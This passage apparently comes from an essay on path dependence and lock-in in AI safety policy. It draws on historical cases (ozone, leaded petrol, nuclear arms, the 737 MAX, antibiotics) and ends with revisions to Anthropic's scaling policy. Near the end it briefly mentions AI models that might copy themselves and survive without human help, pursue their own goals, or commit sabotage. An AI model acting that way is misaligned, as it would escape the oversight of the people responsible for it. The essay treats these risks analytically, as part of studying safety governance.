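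| Rule for the next ball | Average share of red after one more draw, starting from 66.7% | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each colour follows the square of its number of balls | 70.0% | One colour takes every draw from some point on |
| Chance of each colour equals its share | 66.7% | The share settles at a random level |
| A coin toss decides the colour | 62.5% | The share returns to 50% |
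| Draw a ball and add one of the other colour | 58.3% | The share returns to 50% |

Lock-in happens only under the squared rule, where a lead brings a more than proportional advantage. With two red balls and one blue, the chance of drawing red is then 4/5. If the first draw is red, there is a 54% chance that every later draw is red too. Under the original rule, a blue ball is certain to be drawn eventually.

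Arthur's market locks in because of several assumptions that real markets may not meet. The benefit of extra users must keep growing until it outweighs differences in taste. In the example above, if the benefit stopped growing after the first ten users, it could never exceed 1, so buyers would keep following their own taste and the two technologies would share the market. Buyers must also choose separately, without agreeing to switch together, and the owner of the losing technology must be unable to win them back by cutting its price. A lax testing standard could lock in under the same conditions, if each AI company that adopted it made it more attractive to the next and no company could gain by offering a stricter one.

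### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of a poor choice that stuck is the QWERTY keyboard, described by the economic historian Paul David in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes and his partners developed the layout around 1870, partly to stop their typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, but by then typists had learned QWERTY by touch, employers bought the machines their typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had.

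In the 1930s August Dvorak, an educational psychologist, patented a keyboard layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists' faster work repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days. If that is right, employers could easily have profited from retraining their typists, but for decades they didn't do it.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy had measured the progress of its Dvorak and QWERTY typists differently, which favoured the Dvorak layout. Its inventor, August Dvorak, was a naval officer at the time and may have been involved in the tests. They gave more weight to a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the US government's purchasing agency, in which typists needed about 25 days of training on Dvorak's layout just to regain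 their old speed, and then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Ergonomic studies had found little or no advantage for Dvorak's layout. QWERTY had also beaten several rival layouts in the 1880s and 1890s, so its success was not simply an accident.

Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three kinds of path dependence. In the first, the early choice does no harm. Britain drives on the left and France on the right for historical reasons, and neither country is worse off for it. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, as when a family buys a house and the city later builds a motorway beside it. In the third, people could have had something better, given what they knew, but still ended up with something worse. Liebowitz and Margolis considered only this third kind a real failure, and they expected it to be rare in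 markets because anyone who owns a better product can make money by helping people switch to it.

The QWERTY layout did persist. People now use it even on phones, which have no typebars to jam. But the evidence that it slows them down much is weak. Even if David was right that it does, the loss did not grow, since a typist in 1985 lost about as much time to the layout as a typist in 1935.

The argument that firms will correct costly mistakes to make a profit is weaker for safety than for keyboards. A firm keeps the gain from a faster keyboard layout, but its customers have little reason to pay for safety measures that protect strangers.

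### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Paul Pierson, a political scientist, argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that government mostly lacks the mechanisms economists rely on to correct mistakes. Citizens who dislike a law can't switch to another one, as shoppers can with a product, and have to obey it until enough other people agree to change it. People can also disagree for years about whether a law is failing, because there is no measure like a company's profit to show it. Politicians who reform a bad law may suffer politically now and leave the benefits to whoever wins the next election.

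Pierson also pointed out that people in power can change the rules to protect their position, and that they often make laws hard to repeal because they don't trust their successors. This can protect good laws as well as bad ones. A safety agency with its own budget and a fixed term for its director is harder to close than one that exists by order of a minister.

The economists Coate and Morris developed a theory in which policies stick because the people who benefit from them come to have more at stake in keeping them. The same process could make a dropped testing rule hard to bring back. Coate and Morris showed that it can leave everyone, including the beneficiaries, worse off than some other series of policies the government could have followed. For instance, a government might refuse useful temporary help to an industry because it expects never to be able to withdraw the help.

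But a policy may last because it had powerful supporters from the start, even if it has gained none since. Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that decisions executives take without the legislature may be easier to reverse partly because the groups behind them were always too weak to get a law passed. Simply counting how many laws survive therefore does not separate the effect of passing a law from the strength of its supporters. Political scientists have not settled how much a policy contributes to its own survival. *Policy Feedback*, a survey of three decades of research on how policies shape later politics, treats explaining both change and continuity as unfinished work.

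### A century of close votes

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, separated the effect of passing a policy from the strength of its supporters by studying close referendums. He recorded more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in such referendums since 1900, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

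A measure that wins 50.4% of the vote has about as much support as one that wins 49.6%, and rain on polling day might have reversed the two results. If measures that barely passed are much more often in force decades later than measures that barely failed, the vote itself is the likely explanation. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design because it tests for a jump in later outcomes at the threshold.

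Passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed within a few years or decades, but few did after that. Zach Freitas-Groff found the same general pattern in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad, according to a profile of him by Stanford's social science institute, IRiSS. Those samples were much smaller and covered less time.

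Freitas-Groff thinks this happens because people stop paying attention. A referendum puts a subject in the news for a while, then campaigners and politicians move on, and the law stays as the vote left it. Policies persisted less if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the campaign. The expected effect on the state's budget made no difference, so trivial laws that nobody bothered to repeal don't fully explain the result.

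He found no evidence that voters grew to favor a policy after it was adopted, or that policies created their own support over time. This counts against Coate and Morris's account, at least as an explanation of why ordinary state policies last. An AI industry worth trillions of dollars may defend its interests harder than the beneficiaries of most state referendums do, but that claim needs separate evidence.

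Campaigners who keep trying can recover part of what they lost. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land between 1988 and 2012. Places that narrowly rejected a proposal later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than places that narrowly approved one. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Freitas-Groff also found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Similarly, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a narrower safety law, SB 53, a year later.

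There are reasons to expect AI policies to persist less than the results of these referendums. AI is constantly in the news, and referendums that got more attention had less persistent results. Much of the protection also consists of company promises, which a board can change without asking voters, and Freitas-Groff guessed that corporate policies don't last as well as laws. A law can also stay in force after it has stopped doing any good. For example, a law that applies only to models above a certain size would stop protecting people if developers learned to build dangerous models below that size.

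### Persistence over centuries

Many of the best-known studies of persistence compare places instead of votes, and cover several centuries. A researcher may find that people trust each other less today in parts of Africa that lost more of their population to the slave trade. The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that the statistical evidence in many such studies is much weaker than it looks.

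Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in climate, wealth, religion and much else. Maps of two unrelated traits will therefore often seem to match if both traits change gradually from one region to the next. Suppose a study covers 400 districts, but each is so similar to its neighbours that together they provide only as much information as 40 independent ones. Treating all 400 as independent overstates the strength of the evidence by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. A match that would occur by chance one time in three then seems to have a chance of only one in 600.

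Kelly tested 27 studies from leading journals by replacing the historical variable with computer-generated noise that varied gradually across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the present better than the history did. The studies had therefore claimed more certainty than their data could support, though the slave trade and other past events may still have left traces. The choice of what to study is also biased, because researchers rarely write papers about early choices that disappeared within a decade.

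This criticism applies less to Freitas-Groff's study, which compared the winners and losers of nearly tied votes rather than different regions. Chance largely decides which side wins such a vote. The study is better evidence than most of the long-run studies, but it covers a narrower subject.

### The 75% figure

To support early action, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that roughly three-quarters of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. They also wrote that adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes impossible, and gave the insecurity of the internet as an example. They credited the figure to a report for the US Department of Defense, which they described as combining findings from several technologies.

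F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote that report on safety in aircraft acquisition in 1984 for the Logistics Management Institute, a consultancy that works for the US government. The 75% is therefore a forty-year-old estimate from aviation, and applying it to AI is an analogy.

Even for aircraft, the figure is a share of safety decisions, not of the danger. The aerospace engineers van Tooren, Schut and colleagues cite studies in which at least 20% of the root causes of accidents arose in the design stages. Both figures can be true, because if designers make 75 out of 100 safety decisions early and get nearly all of them right, those decisions may cause few accidents. Safe designs can also become unsafe years later, when changes in the equipment or its use invalidate the assumptions behind the original safety analysis.

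Showing that early work is worth more requires knowing how many early decisions are wrong and how much more it costs to fix them later. Van Tooren and colleagues agree with Hendrycks and Mazeika that safety problems found late are often difficult and expensive to resolve, which is a sounder argument for starting early than the 75% figure.

Early choices may also stick less in AI models than in aircraft. An airliner can fly for thirty years with the same wings, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, so the early stage of development recurs often. Some things do carry over from one model to the next, including training methods, staff habits and the features customers depend on, so early choices about these are the most likely to stick.

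### Lasting and getting worse

Some of the confusion about early choices comes from equating lasting harm with growing harm. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to AI scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society and nobody effectively resists. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines two such scenarios and finds that every feedback in them makes the danger worse. He still includes path dependence and lock-in among the forces that will shape the future of AI. This is consistent with his objection because he also expects conflict and organised opposition, which could change the course of events. However, he uses historical comparisons only as illustrations and does not measure how strong the opposition would be.

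The referendum results give a rough measure of how quickly an early choice fades. On the day after a vote, the gap between the two groups of policies is 100 percentage points, since all the winners have passed and none of the losers have. A century later it is still about 40. The gap therefore shrinks by around 1% a year on average, a carry-over factor of 0.99, although most of the fading happened in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff also checked whether policies led to stronger versions of themselves or provoked a backlash, and found only slight signs of either.

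His data can't rule out growing harm, because he recorded whether a policy was in force, not how that affected people. Suppose two states each narrowly reject an AI safety law, and each starts with a shortfall of 2 and no outside pressure. The carry-over factor is 0.99 in one state and 1.2 in the other. After ten years, the shortfall is 1.8 in the first and 12.4 in the second. Neither state has the law, so a study like his would record the same persistence in both.

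## What happened to other technologies that started to go wrong?

Unlike the referendums, some technologies have left records of the harm itself in measurements of ozone, lead and warheads. Researchers have closely studied the six cases below, which ended very differently.

In the table, a harm counts as known once someone has published good evidence or a well-founded warning of it. The turn is when the harm, or its main source, began to shrink.

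| Case | Harm began | Harm known | Measured change | What turned it | Time from known to turn | Did the repair last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | By the late 1970s | 1974 in theory, 1985 by measurement | October ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica: about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s, about 200 in 1984 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years from the theory, 2 from the measurement | Yes, despite illegal production in the 2010s |
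| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924 for workers, 1965 for the public | Average lead in Americans' blood, in micrograms per decilitre: 14.6 in 1976, 9.2 in 1980 | US exhaust rules, 1970–75 | About 50 years for workers, 10 for the public | Yes; the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
| Nuclear arsenals | 1945 | 1945 | About 70,300 warheads in 1986, 12,187 in 2026 | End of the Cold War | About 41 years | Partly; usable warheads rose from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 in 2026 |
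| Airline safety overall | 1920s | At once | One death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one per 13.7 million in 2018–22 | Decades of crash investigations | No single turn | Yes, so far |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | November 2018 | 189 deaths in the first crash, 157 in the second | Worldwide grounding, March 2019 | 4 months | The software repair did, but Boeing had a serious factory fault in 2024 |
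| Internet security | 1988 | 1973 | New software flaws catalogued per year: about 6,500 in 2016, about 40,000 in 2024 | Nothing overall | Over 50 years so far | Web encryption has lasted |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1940s | 1940 | Penicillin-resistant share of staphylococci in one London hospital: 14% in 1946, 59% in 1948 | Nothing worldwide | Over 80 years so far | Some local repairs have lasted |

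### Two products of one inventor

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to invent both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

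The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. World production dipped but then grew again, because other industries kept finding uses for them. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. They soon strengthened it to require a complete phase-out.

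Several things made phasing out CFCs easier. Voters in the countries that made most of them feared skin cancer, and satellite pictures let them see the ozone hole. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein showed in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that, by the American government's own estimates, the country would gain from the cuts even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed once they seemed likely again, and it could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

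The damage persisted, but it did not cause further damage. CFC-12, one of the most common of these chemicals, lasts about a century in the air, so its yearly carry-over factor is about 0.99. Even with almost all production stopped, the World Meteorological Organization's 2022 assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066. The treaty also needed monitoring to catch violations. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about a year of the discovery.

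Leaded petrol took much longer. General Motors wanted an additive to stop engines knocking, and Midgley found that a lead compound worked. It went on sale in 1923, and the following year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Several cities banned the fuel, but a government committee found no good grounds for a national ban. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money, dominated research on the subject for the next four decades. He argued that people had always carried some lead in their bodies, and that small amounts did no harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern Americans carried far more lead than was natural.

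The harm was hard to see, because a child who lost a few IQ points looked like any other child. It also fell on the public, while the makers of the additive kept the profits. Ethanol was a possible substitute, as Midgley himself had shown that it prevented knocking, but nobody could patent it. The United States finally changed course because of an effort to reduce smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 pushed carmakers towards catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so from 1975 most new cars needed unleaded fuel, and the powerful car industry now wanted lead removed.

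Blood samples soon showed the benefit of limiting lead in petrol, and that evidence helped to protect the limits. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered loosening them, but the health evidence was by then so strong that it tightened them instead. Innospec, the remaining producer of the lead additive, looked for customers abroad, and in 2010 it admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, though many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

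### Why airlines keep getting safer

Air travel has become safer in nearly every decade, so it had no comparable decline. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a flight in 2018–22 was about 39 times less likely to die than one in 1968–77. Their figures predate the two large crashes of 2025, in Washington and Ahmedabad, but those would not undo most of that gain. Investigators examine each crash and publish the cause, and regulators can then require every airline to fix it. An airline also loses passengers, aircraft and crew in a crash, so it has strong reasons of its own to cooperate.

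That system weakened during the development of the Boeing 737 MAX. Airbus had started selling a more efficient aircraft, and Boeing responded by fitting bigger engines to its old 737. To make the new version handle like the old one, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a reason to describe the changes as small. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft, let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking.

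A faulty sensor reading brought down a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018. Boeing and the FAA warned pilots in November and began work on a fix, but they let the aircraft keep flying. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

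That is the fastest correction in the table. The victims were identifiable, the flight recorders showed the cause, and airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime. Few regulators had to agree, and once China and Europe had acted, the FAA could not easily refuse to follow. But even with a known fault and a frightening estimate, regulators did not ground the aircraft until a second crash. As with the Space Shuttle, the part was also easier to repair than the organisation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had not refitted its bolts, and the FAA limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build.

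### Nuclear arsenals, and the end of New START

The danger of nuclear weapons was clear from the start. The United States used two on Japanese cities in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Each side then built more because the other had. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's total reached about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen by 83%.

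Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the cuts in nuclear arsenals came in the 1990s, although officials often credit arms control treaties for them. The Cold War had just ended, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. In the terms of the shortfall formula, outside pressure dropped and the arsenals shrank. Treaties still mattered, because they let each side check that the other was making cuts too. Only two governments had to agree, and both were spending heavily on weapons they no longer expected to need. No nuclear war had shown them the consequences of failure, so fear, near misses and public protest had to motivate them instead of accidents.

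The decline in usable nuclear warheads has partly reversed. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the number at 9,272 in 2017, the lowest point, and 9,745 at the beginning of 2026, an increase of about half a percent a year. The total number of warheads is still falling, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute this entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. Part of the latest rise in usable warheads comes from a revised estimate of Russia's forces.

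New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two sides also inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement of weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Russia halted inspections and data exchanges in 2023, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, though both countries said they still kept to the limits.

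President Putin had offered to observe New START's main limits for another year. President Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one that included China. China refuses to accept limits until the United States and Russia cut their much larger arsenals. It has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

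Experts disagreed about what would happen after New START lapsed. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, told a Senate committee that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading extra warheads onto its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Russia Matters, expected Russia to keep its numbers fairly stable and compete in cheaper and less regulated kinds of weapon. The most recent full count is for January 2026, a month before the treaty lapsed, so it doesn't show which prediction was right. Slow production may limit both countries for a while. According to Kristensen and Korda, Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and the American Sentinel missile will cost about 81% more than planned.

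Diplomacy has gone badly since. In March France said that it would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it had. In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a document, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments. Six months after the treaty between the United States and Russia expired, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, said the two countries still had no arms control, and its source saw no dialogue under way. An American official has also defended preparations to resume explosive nuclear tests, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

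On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms since the expiry. They promised further dialogue and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but reached no concrete agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that officials had expected little. Trump said, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," which is a fair description of lock-in.

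This decline could plausibly reinforce itself. Without inspections and notices, each side knows less about the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that both will make worst-case assumptions, and both can add warheads to existing missiles quickly. Each addition would then give the other side a reason to add more. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, thinks a self-reinforcing cycle has begun, although he was talking about great-power security in general. The arsenals' growth of half a percent a year does not look like such a cycle yet. The safeguards have collapsed much faster than the arsenals have grown, so counting only warheads would miss most of the decline.

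### Where no general turn came

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the early internet as an example of safety that came too late. Its engineers worked mostly with people they trusted, and they designed many protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, without security in mind. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because in December 1973 the engineer Bob Metcalfe circulated a memo complaining of weak passwords and intruders on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread across the network and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on it.

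In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson explained that such warnings achieve so little because a company gains by selling insecure software early, while its customers and strangers suffer the losses from break-ins. Some companies responded when customers grew angry. After a series of worms in 2001, Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months so that its programmers could look for security flaws. The number of flaws catalogued each year has still risen about sixfold since 2016. That increase overstates the decline in security, because there is more software now and more people are searching it for flaws.

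Internet security improved faster where a few companies could act for everyone. By Mozilla's count, the share of pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from 46% at the start of 2017 to 77% at the end of 2018. A charity had begun to give away the necessary certificates, and browser makers began to mark unencrypted sites as insecure. Routing has been slower to change. Tens of thousands of separate networks announce which addresses they can reach, and for decades other networks mostly accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008, a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube within Pakistan took it offline across much of the world. It took until 2024 for networks to publish signed proof of origin for half of the main routes.

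Antibiotic resistance is the clearest case of a decline that reinforces itself. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply and spread to other patients. Doctors then switch to a stronger drug, and bacteria become resistant to that too. In 1940, before penicillin was on sale, two of its developers had already found a bacterial enzyme that destroyed it. The microbiologist Mary Barber later found that the share of staphylococci resistant to penicillin at Hammersmith Hospital in London rose from 14% to 38% to 59% in successive years.

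When people stop using an antibiotic, resistance to it sometimes falls and sometimes persists. In 1995, Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to chickens to make them grow faster. In one common type of gut bacteria in Danish broiler chickens, resistance to it fell from 73% to 6% in five years. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides by 97% during the 1990s, yet at one London hospital, resistance to those drugs in *E. coli* rose from 40% to 46%. The carry-over factor was therefore well below 1 in the chickens and about 1 in the hospital. Resistance fades if it slows the bacteria's growth, but it can last if it barely slows growth or if it travels with genes that protect the bacteria from other drugs.

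The world has found no general remedy for antibiotic resistance. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic gets a small benefit, while the harm falls on strangers later, and death certificates often don't mention resistance. Bacteria eventually become resistant to each new antibiotic, and a company that develops one earns little if doctors sensibly keep it in reserve. To slow resistance, millions of doctors, farmers and patients would have to change how they use antibiotics. An international study in *The Lancet* in 2024 estimated that resistance killed 1.06 million people in 1990 and 1.14 million in 2021, and forecast 1.91 million deaths in 2050. The world's population grew by about half between 1990 and 2021, so the death rate fell. This was mainly because fewer young children caught serious infections.

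Smaller systems have done better. English hospitals reported about 7,700 bloodstream infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant staphylococcus, in 2003–04. The government made hospital managers responsible for halving that number, and it had fallen to about 1,100 by 2011–12. Staff achieved this mostly through hygiene, which prevents infection whether or not the bacteria are resistant.

### Why the six cases give no base rate

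Six hand-picked cases cannot show how often declines reverse. The picture would be gloomier with asbestos, opioids and plastic waste, and happier with lifts, anaesthetics and domestic gas. People remember disasters and celebrated repairs, but forget problems that were fixed with little publicity. In the 1950s, American children sometimes suffocated inside discarded refrigerators, whose doors latched from the outside. Congress passed a law in 1956 requiring doors that open from within, and few people now remember the problem. The record also leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet.

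A technology that ended in extinction would leave no one to record it. Suppose that 100 civilisations each develop six technologies, each with a 20% chance of destroying its makers. About 26 of the civilisations survive all six. Their historians find six technologies and no extinctions, and may conclude that technologies tend to turn out well. Historians in a civilisation whose technologies were harmless would see the same record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of safety, because in this example a civilisation is about four times as likely to survive and have historians if its technologies are harmless. Even on that view, a long list of repaired technologies is much weaker evidence than it seems.

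Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of technologies that began to do harm and tracked what happened to each one, but there are systematic studies of narrower groups. Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson (2016) examined 462 medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of side effects. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and it had not consistently shortened over the decades. Fewer than one in ten were withdrawn in every country. The study includes only withdrawn medicines, so it can't show what share of harmful ones stay on sale.

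The European Environment Agency published two collections of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. Most of the cases are hazards that governments were slow to act on, and the agency chose them for that reason. One chapter looked for the opposite mistake by examining 88 supposed false alarms, and judged that only four were false alarms. This is evidence against the claim that early warnings are mostly hysteria, but it doesn't show how often people heed correct warnings.

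A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues comes closest to a base rate, though it covers treaties rather than technologies. They gathered 224 studies and concluded that most international treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects, apart from those on trade and finance. Enforcement provisions were the only design feature they found that seemed to help. The Montreal Protocol was backed by trade restrictions, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary treaty achieves.

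### Which declines reverse, and how AI compares

There are so few cases, and they differ in so many ways, that almost any explanation of why things turned around will fit. Still, some popular explanations fit poorly. The number of parties that have to agree matters less than one might expect, since nearly 200 countries joined the ozone treaty while three nuclear powers can't agree on a limit. Each country gained from protecting the ozone layer even if others delayed, whereas a nuclear power fears being the only one to disarm. Having a substitute isn't enough, since ethanol was available from the start and lead still stayed in gasoline for half a century.

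People corrected these technologies more readily when they could trace the harm to its source and when someone powerful stood to gain from the change. DuPont could sell new chemicals, and carmakers needed unleaded fuel. Airlines lose money when their aircraft crash. Software companies and antibiotic users mostly pass the harm on to others, and the problems they cause have been only partly fixed.

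AI meets some of these conditions. Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable systems, so many fewer people would have to change their behaviour than with antibiotics. These companies depend on scarce chips, which governments can count. That advantage weakens once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. Companies also suffer from some of their own failures, and the incidents of 2026 led companies to pause some work.

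Profit mostly discourages AI companies from holding back. Nobody yet sells an equally capable system that is known to be safe, so a company that holds back gives up income with nothing to replace it. Abiri argues that rules can create a market for safe systems, and DuPont's renewed search for substitutes supports the general point. Abiri also credits environmental standards with producing the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, which is too strong because subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped both companies. Governments have often taken the companies' side. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

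Tracing the harm is also difficult. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took tourists down to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted its submersible with sensors to detect damage to the hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody treated it as an emergency, and the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The supplement argues that AI researchers likewise have measurements but no theory of which readings are dangerous.

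The comparison is a little unfair. Engineers outside OceanGate understood the danger and warned the company, which suggests that an independent inspector with the power to stop the dives would have saved five lives. AI testers sometimes find faults that developers can fix. But it is harder to answer the supplement's other argument, that navies learned to build safe submarines by losing many unsafe ones and humanity can't learn that way from a system that kills everyone.

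Nearly all the repairs in these cases depended on people being able to fail more than once. The 737 MAX was not fixed until it had crashed twice, even though regulators understood the fault after the first crash. Slow repair is a problem even when people can survive the harm. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning, and it is among the quicker successes here. If correcting AI took that long, developers would release dozens of models between the warning and the correction.

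## Did AI safety commitments decline steadily from 2023 to mid-2026?

Nobody measures AI safety the way the Halley Bay station measured ozone, but changes in AI companies' safety policies can be traced because the companies date and number each version and usually explain what changed. Between September 2023 and June 2026, the leading companies weakened several of their promises about future, more dangerous models but strengthened some of the protections they were using. Government commitments were just as uneven, and the retreats came in bursts.

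### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at Level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level required stricter safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

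The promise made little allowance for competition. Anthropic said it might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small.

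The company has since published seven revisions. The table covers the first six.

| Version | Date | What became looser | What became stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception for competition | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
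| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; the strongest security becomes a recommendation to the whole industry | Regular public reports on risk; published safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Nothing of substance | Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Nothing | The Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |

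The seventh, in May 2026, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Two of the changes in version 2.0 followed lapses. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin it had promised. The new version doubled the three-month interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. This looks like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, but Anthropic's explanations are plausible. It said the old schedule had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin. Anthropic also disclosed the lapses itself, whereas NASA's managers rarely disclosed theirs with foam.

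Two later changes were more awkwardly timed. Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it put Level 3 protections into use, so the standard became easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. A model that could do this work would have crossed a threshold that obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and it published a report on sabotage risk though this was not required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed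 the threshold.

### What replaced it

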